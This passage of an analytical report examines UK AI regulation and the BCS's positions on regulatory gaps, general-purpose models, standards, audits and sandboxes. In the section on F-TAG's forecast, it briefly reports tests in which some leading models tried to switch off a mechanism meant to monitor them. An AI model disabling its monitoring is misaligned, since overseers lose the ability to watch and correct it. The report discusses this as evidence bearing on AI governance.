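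The Bristol academics also objected that ministers had decided to rely on existing regulators without first mapping their remits and powers. Nobody could therefore tell which uses of AI would escape regulation, and the academics thought policing was an especially clear example. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) judged the plan on its coverage, regulators' capability and the urgency of action, and made 18 recommendations. The institute found "significant gaps" in recruitment, policing and parts of the private sector, according to UKTN's *UK AI regulation has 'significant gaps'* (2023), and proposed an ombudsman for people affected by AI.

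The Professional Standards Authority's *Response to the Government consultation on the White Paper* (2023) warned that regulating the use of AI might leave professional regulation, BCS's own area of interest, without a clear policy. The authority, which oversees the regulators of health professionals, also complained that the government had not involved those regulators in its proposals.

Ministers had accepted in the white paper that some risks fall between regulators. In 2024 they promised to review gaps in regulators' powers. This largely conceded the point about mapping, but they had already chosen the design. They did not adopt the idea of an ombudsman, even though most respondents thought existing routes to redress were inadequate. BCS shared part of the critics' concern, since it asked for checks on police exemptions. Its only proposal for uses that no regulator covered was better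 professional practice.

The Bristol academics thought the white paper offered no way to close the gap in regulators' digital skills. One of them, Sanchez-Graells, complained in *What's the rush* that most new money was going to research and industrial projects instead of regulators that were already short of resources. Later figures support him. The government gave its Foundation Model Taskforce £100 million in 2023 and promised regulators £10 million in 2024. Ministers could reply that the taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute, built expertise that regulators would use. They said they were considering more flexible pay for regulators' specialists.

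The gaps are the most serious of these problems, because money and training cannot help a regulator that has no power to act. They do not prove that the UK needed a single AI regulator, which would itself have overlapped with every existing body. The government could have kept the sector regulators, given them the duty and any missing powers, and added an ombudsman.

### General-purpose models

Regulating AI by its use works best when a system has one main use. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can support thousands of products in different sectors, and its developer may not know what they are. A flaw in the model may affect every product built on it, while each regulator sees only the cases in its own field.

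The government illustrated the problem in 2024 with an invented accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier. The tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, Ms Smith, who brings a discrimination claim. The supplier built the tool on a foreign company's model, which had learned from biased employment records. Under equality law, the accountancy firm would usually be liable, although it was least able to find or fix the fault.

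BCS had raised a related concern in 2022, when it warned that digital products depend on long supply chains across several countries, in which suppliers constantly update or replace components. It wanted AI regulators to focus on how organisations govern these supply chains. But it expected the organisation at the end of the chain to manage the risk, which is difficult when the supplier is a large foreign company that discloses little about its model.

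By February 2024 the government had partly changed its mind. It still preferred to regulate how the large majority of AI systems were used, but acknowledged that this approach might miss significant risks from highly capable general-purpose models and leave their developers unaccountable. It proposed that any future binding rules should apply to the few companies that build the most powerful models. Officials would identify those models by the computing power used to train them and by tests of their capabilities. This amounts to regulating a technology, which Parmar had praised ministers 11 months earlier for avoiding. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) credited the government with strengthening its "initially light-touch approach".

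### F-TAG's forecast and AI in late 2026

The gap would matter less if very powerful models were far off, as F-TAG believed in May 2023. It described the idea that "too powerful" AI would emerge in the next six months, "or even six years", as "somewhat misleading". It gave three main reasons: large language models had not significantly improved machines' ability to reason, their rapid progress might not continue, and most AI that was having an impact was narrow.

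F-TAG's six-month prediction was right. Its six-year prediction runs until May 2029, but the reasons it gave have already proved wrong. It had written that language models might do badly at basic maths, but in July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. The leading models are not narrow either, since by late 2026 the same model could write software, analyse images and work through long tasks on a computer.

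F-TAG did not define "too powerful". If it meant too powerful for people to control reliably, there are already warning signs. In tests that the safety organisation Apollo Research published in December 2024, some leading models tried to switch off a mechanism meant to monitor them. In July 2025 researchers from several AI companies and institutes warned that developers might lose the ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning.

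A government that had planned for six quiet years would have been unprepared, though none of this shows that AI has escaped human control. F-TAG's practical advice has held up better than its forecast. It correctly expected language models to work with more tools and with images and sound, and it said that most experts worried about the lack of basic safeguards. However, it thought the missing safeguards were a matter of governance, not technical innovation. Developers who cannot reliably monitor their models need both better governance and better technical tools.

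### The state of UK law

The government's February 2024 response created no new legal duties. Ministers still planned a trial period before deciding whether to impose a legal duty on regulators. They predicted that every country would eventually need binding rules for the most capable models, but relied in the meantime on companies' voluntary commitments. The AI Safety Institute could test models but was not a regulator.

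Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in July 2024 and said in that month's King's Speech that it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. By the end of 2025 it had not introduced such a bill, and the duty on regulators had not become law. The UK was still relying on existing regulators and general laws, though legislation in 2026 could have changed this.

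Parliament changed data protection law through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which gave organisations more freedom to automate important decisions about people. People kept the right to contest those decisions and ask for human intervention. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute said an earlier version of these reforms, which lapsed before the election, would worsen "an already-poor landscape of redress and accountability", according to Computer Weekly's *'Significant gaps' in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. The right to contest a decision is useful only to people who know about it and can afford to pursue a complaint.

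## Technical standards, audit and sandboxes

### What BCS wanted standards to do

Regulators with few AI specialists cannot inspect every system by hand, so BCS wanted AI systems to be easier to check. A technical standard is an agreed specification for a product, process or management system. If suppliers follow the same standard when they test and document their systems, regulators can compare the systems and use software for much of the checking.

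In September 2022 BCS proposed six principles to add to the government's list:

- Systems should have safeguards that keep them technically sound and ethical in exceptional circumstances that their makers could reasonably foresee.
- Organisations should show that they have looked for foreseeable unintended consequences and acted to reduce them.
- Systems should comply with standards, so that auditors can examine them with digital tools.
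- Audit data should come in a standard format that regulators' computers can process.
- Organisations should, where necessary, record a system's outputs to show that the results are appropriate and ethical.
- Organisations should be able to govern software supply chains that cross several legal jurisdictions.

The items on standards, audit data and recorded outputs cover methods of enforcement. A regulator can do little to enforce a principle such as fairness if it cannot see what a system decided.

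BCS accepted that records of a system's outputs might contain personal data and create a further data protection problem. To check whether a recruitment tool favours men, for example, an employer has to keep the tool's scores together with each applicant's sex. But BCS argued that without such records, an organisation could not prove that its system was acceptable or answer an accusation of bias. The argument is sound, although BCS did not suggest how long organisations should keep the records or who should see them. An employer could reduce the risk by storing names separately and deleting the records after a fixed period.

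None of the six became a separate principle in the white paper. Ministers treated standards as tools that regulators should encourage companies to use, so a company could ignore them unless a customer, a regulator or a law required them.

### Flexible rules and shared methods

BCS also asked for "minimal divergence" from the EU's approach, so that UK companies could compete more easily in European markets. The EU was then drafting its AI Act, which places binding duties on systems it classes as high-risk. But in a news item about its 2022 response, BCS quoted Adam Leon Smith welcoming a "more flexible approach" than the EU's. In March 2023, Rashik Parmar praised the AI regulation white paper, which created no new legal duties.

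Smith reconciled the two by proposing that the UK decide for itself which uses of AI to restrict, but use the same international standards as the EU for testing and documenting systems. A company that makes software for reading X-rays could then test it once and use the results in both markets. The NEPC similarly thought in 2023 that the UK could not realistically develop its own standards for a technology that crosses borders, but could tailor how it applied international ones.

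The formula would make it cheaper to comply with two sets of rules, but exporters would still have to follow both. A British company that sells recruitment software in Germany must meet the AI Act's requirements even if UK rules are looser. Flexibility therefore mainly helps companies that sell only in the UK. The "what" and the "how" are also hard to separate, since a standard for testing bias may have to specify which groups to compare and how large a difference to accept.

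Convergence also depends on the EU choosing the same standards, and the results so far are mixed. The UK government drafted a voluntary code on the cyber security of AI, and Smith and other BCS experts joined a roundtable on it in 2024. In 2025 ETSI, a European standards body, published a technical specification based on the code. But for the AI Act's rules on quality management, European standards bodies began writing their own standard instead of relying on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation. They did so because the Act addresses the risks that products pose to people, while ISO/IEC 42001 starts from an organisation's own objectives.

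Sir Patrick Vallance addressed the same tension through timing in the UK government's *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* of March 2023. He favoured diverging from other countries' rules while a technology is new, then using sandboxes and testbeds, and finally harmonising internationally. This sequence would let BCS hold both its positions at different stages. However, the EU legislated early, which left British exporters little time to benefit from divergence.

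### F-TAG's alternative to a pause

Standards and audits were also central to BCS's case against pausing AI development, which F-TAG set out in the paper BCS published in May 2023. F-TAG argued that governments were unlikely to agree to the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's open letter. It also argued that some companies, criminals and countries would carry on regardless and might gain an advantage, and that a pause would delay research on problems such as climate change and disease.

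The objection about research is weak because it misdescribes the proposal. F-TAG wrote of "pausing all AI research and development", but the letter's signatories wanted to pause only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. They said they did not mean AI development in general. Most work on medical scans or climate models could have continued.

F-TAG's argument about unequal compliance was stronger, since a pause that only careful developers observed would help their less careful rivals. Supporters of a pause could reply that very few companies could train such large models in 2023, so a pause would have been easier to monitor. The United States and China would still have had to agree to it.

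F-TAG instead proposed independent audits, sandboxes and carefully monitored use, with strong health warnings and informed consent. It wanted registered professionals to develop AI, and better computing education to help the public understand it. Whoever deployed a system would have to state its intended use. Warnings and consent suit someone who chooses to use a chatbot, but they do little for a job applicant who cannot realistically refuse to have an employer's system process her CV.

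The letter's signatories had also called for independent experts to audit safety measures. They disagreed with F-TAG over whether developers of the most powerful models should wait for such checks. F-TAG's own timetable weakened its case, because it did not expect formal audits to be possible for at least 12 to 18 months, during which companies would keep releasing models. The timetable also weakened the case for the pause, which would have ended long before the standards were ready.

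### How an audit would work

F-TAG's model was the system that the UK already uses to certify products from protective equipment to telecoms chips:

1. Experts agree on a certifiable standard, with requirements precise enough for a product or service to pass or fail.
2. An auditor checks the product against the standard. The auditor must itself have accreditation from the UK Accreditation Service, which confirms that it is competent and impartial.
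3. Professional registration gives further assurance about the individuals who do the work.

An auditor could set an easy test if there were no standard, and a company could choose a lenient auditor if there were no accreditation. Registration adds less, because accreditation already includes checking that an auditor's staff are competent. Its main added benefit is that a professional body can still discipline individuals after they change employer.

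The EU's draft law would require high-risk AI to undergo a "conformity assessment", a formal check that a product meets set requirements. But in May 2023 there were no accredited certification schemes or auditors for AI, and F-TAG said that the many companies selling "audit-like services" were no more regulated than AI developers.

ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, sooner than F-TAG had expected. It requires an organisation to have AI policies, assess the risks and keep improving how it manages them, and auditors can certify that it does. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for those auditors. The steps F-TAG described are now possible for an organisation's management of AI.

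Technical standards for AI products are still mostly missing. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 can show that a company has a process for finding bias, but not that its recruitment tool is fair. The NEPC explained why a product standard is harder to write than a process standard. Engineers can measure a model by its accuracy, but they have to judge a self-driving car by its accidents and by how far AI contributed to them. An accurate model may still perform badly if its interface confuses the user. Some systems can also respond differently to the same input, so no set of tests can cover everything they might do.

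The NEPC pointed to more specific work by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an international professional body, on verifying autonomous systems and making them fail safely. It expected each sector to adapt the fail-safe standard, because a robot in a nuclear plant and a car on a public road need different definitions of "safe enough".

It also warned that established companies tend to set standards, because committee seats often go to those who can afford to attend. A small supplier might then have to pay for an audit against requirements its larger rivals wrote. The NEPC wanted the UK to play an active part in international standards work. This would give the country more influence but would not help small companies or charities with the cost of taking part. Public funding for them to attend would address that more directly.

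### The government's assurance roadmap

Before it turned to auditors, the government consulted in late 2024 on a cheaper check, a self-assessment questionnaire for organisations called AI Management Essentials. Six BCS specialists reviewed the tool, and BCS reported in January 2025 that they found it a valuable starting point but wanted more support for small and medium-sized businesses. Self-assessment gives customers little protection from careless companies, though it can help honest ones find their weaknesses.

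In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its roadmap for trusted third-party AI assurance. DSIT planned to bring together a group of organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics for people who test and audit AI, and then a framework of the skills they need. These would form the basis for professional certification or registration. The group would also work out what information AI companies should give their auditors. An £11 million fund would support new testing methods.

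Ministers thus began with the auditors, while F-TAG's model began with a standard. The ministers' approach is sensible while product standards are scarce, since a skilled auditor can adapt when a method becomes outdated. But two skilled auditors may reach different conclusions about the same system if they have no agreed test, and a voluntary code does not bind companies that choose an auditor outside the scheme.

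The plan is the closest the government has come to BCS's request for an AI profession, although it covers people who check AI systems, not those who build them. F-TAG had suggested in 2023 that sandboxes could test what skills and registration AI assurance professionals should have. BCS could also gain members from a new assurance profession.

### Safety cases and trade secrets

The safety roundtable that BCS led for the NEPC on 5 June 2023 considered safety cases as a different way to show that a system is safe. A safety case is a written account of the hazards a system poses in a particular setting, how serious the risks are and what its operator is doing to reduce them. According to the NEPC, participants thought that publishing safety cases would give other developers examples to follow and help the public trust AI. Researchers at the University of York had already issued guidance on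 writing safety cases for machine learning.

Safety cases suit AI better than a fixed checklist because each one covers a particular use. In one, a hospital could explain what happens if a diagnostic tool misses a tumour and who would notice. But an organisation that writes its own safety case may overlook or play down a hazard, so someone independent has to review it.

Participants also objected that a detailed safety case might reveal an AI company's trade secrets to its competitors. One participant therefore wanted public bodies to publish theirs first. That would help in health care and welfare, although public bodies often buy their systems from private suppliers, who could raise the same objection. A company could instead publish a summary and show the full case to a regulator or auditor in confidence. BCS took a similar position on sandboxes in 2026, when it called for a public register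 with high-level findings but wanted to withhold test details that would help companies cheat.

The roundtable also discussed accrediting both the development and the use of AI. Participants observed that new tools were making it easier for less experienced people to build AI models, which could lower the quality of the models. They wanted any accreditation to cover a system's whole life, since later updates can make a safe product unsafe.

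### Where the sandbox idea came from

BCS said it had "successfully argued" for sandboxes, but many others also supported the idea. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services, opened a sandbox in 2016. The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019) records that by April 2019 the FCA was exploring one that would involve several regulators.

Vallance's review, which the white paper credited, is the most direct source of the sandbox proposal. He recommended that a multi-regulator sandbox for AI be running within six months. Computer Weekly reported that he had taken advice from Priya Lakhani, the founder of an AI education company, and Matt Clifford, who chaired a government research agency, but did not mention BCS. The UK government accepted the recommendation and promised more detail. The trade association techUK presented his recommendations as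 its own. BCS was probably one of several organisations that supported an existing idea, and nothing suggests that its support was decisive.

Vallance had proposed a live test with some rules relaxed and no risk of fines. The advice service that followed in 2024, run by four regulators, could answer companies' questions but did not suspend any rules.

### The 40% figure

F-TAG wrote that sandboxes in the UK had proved "40% faster at getting products to market", citing an academic article from 2022. The figure goes back to the FCA's 2019 evaluation, where it covered only the time the FCA took to decide on applications for authorisation. Insurance intermediaries and payments firms that entered the sandbox waited about 60% as long as standard applicants.

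The FCA warned that its samples were relatively small. Its timings also left out the weeks of help that sandbox firms received before they applied, so the total time to market may have fallen by less than 40%. But sandbox firms tended to have more complicated business models, which might otherwise have taken longer to assess. The FCA said it could not know how they would have fared without its support. The figure also covers financial firms, not AI products, many of which need no authorisation.

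The government repeated the claim in October 2025, when DSIT's call for evidence, *AI Growth Lab*, cited the 40% figure in support of sandboxes that change the law for their participants. The FCA's sandbox is a poor example of these, because its firms had to meet the same legal conditions for authorisation as any other applicant. They probably saved time through expert help and limited permissions suited to small trials. If so, the figure is stronger evidence for improving access to regulators than for suspending rules.

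### BCS and the AI Growth Lab

The AI Growth Lab would go further than earlier British sandboxes by letting ministers modify or suspend particular rules for companies in supervised, time-limited trials. Ministers could then make successful changes permanent through secondary legislation, which Parliament usually examines less closely than a full Act. The government proposed "red lines" around consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property.

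*BCS' response to the AI Growth Lab consultation* (Penketh, 2026) is based on the views of four BCS Fellows. They expected the Lab to make it "somewhat easier" to develop or adopt AI, the option between "much easier" and no effect. They saw few rules that blocked AI outright. Companies' main difficulty was uncertainty about how existing law applied, such as when training a model on personal data. BCS therefore valued joint guidance from regulators more than exemptions, which fits the FCA's experience.

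BCS warned against broadly switching off core protections. It would allow narrow, reversible changes, such as longer reporting deadlines, if they were decided case by case and had an end date. It wanted public reporting and a statutory committee of regulators and independent experts to oversee the Lab. In response to a government question, BCS said a successful trial would not justify faster powers to make changes permanent.

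These limits are difficult to draw in one of the government's own examples. The law on medical radiation requires a registered professional to take responsibility for each scan and its interpretation, so an AI system cannot do the job alone, however accurate it is. The government suggested that the Lab could test a change to this rule. BCS said that clinical safety constraints and radiation dose limits must remain in force, but did not say whether human sign-off was one of those constraints or a procedure that a trial could relax.

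BCS still wanted to stay close to EU rules. It recommended checking how the Lab would fit the AI Act's criteria for sandboxes, and wanted the Lab to help companies meet the Act's requirements on data, accuracy and security. But its answer on priorities was inconsistent. It advised against importing foreign risk categories "wholesale", then said the Lab should follow the EU's definitions of high-risk systems. Smith's distinction does not resolve this, because a list of high-risk uses is part of the "what".

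BCS also feared that large companies would crowd out small ones, and proposed a cap on how many projects each company could run. Demand for places may well exceed supply, as the FCA's newer sandbox for AI received 132 applications and supported 23 firms (*Theme 4*). The Royal Statistical Society also expected the Lab to make AI "somewhat easier" to adopt, but in RSS (2026) it said the Lab would not address the most significant barriers, such as a lack of skills and expertise.
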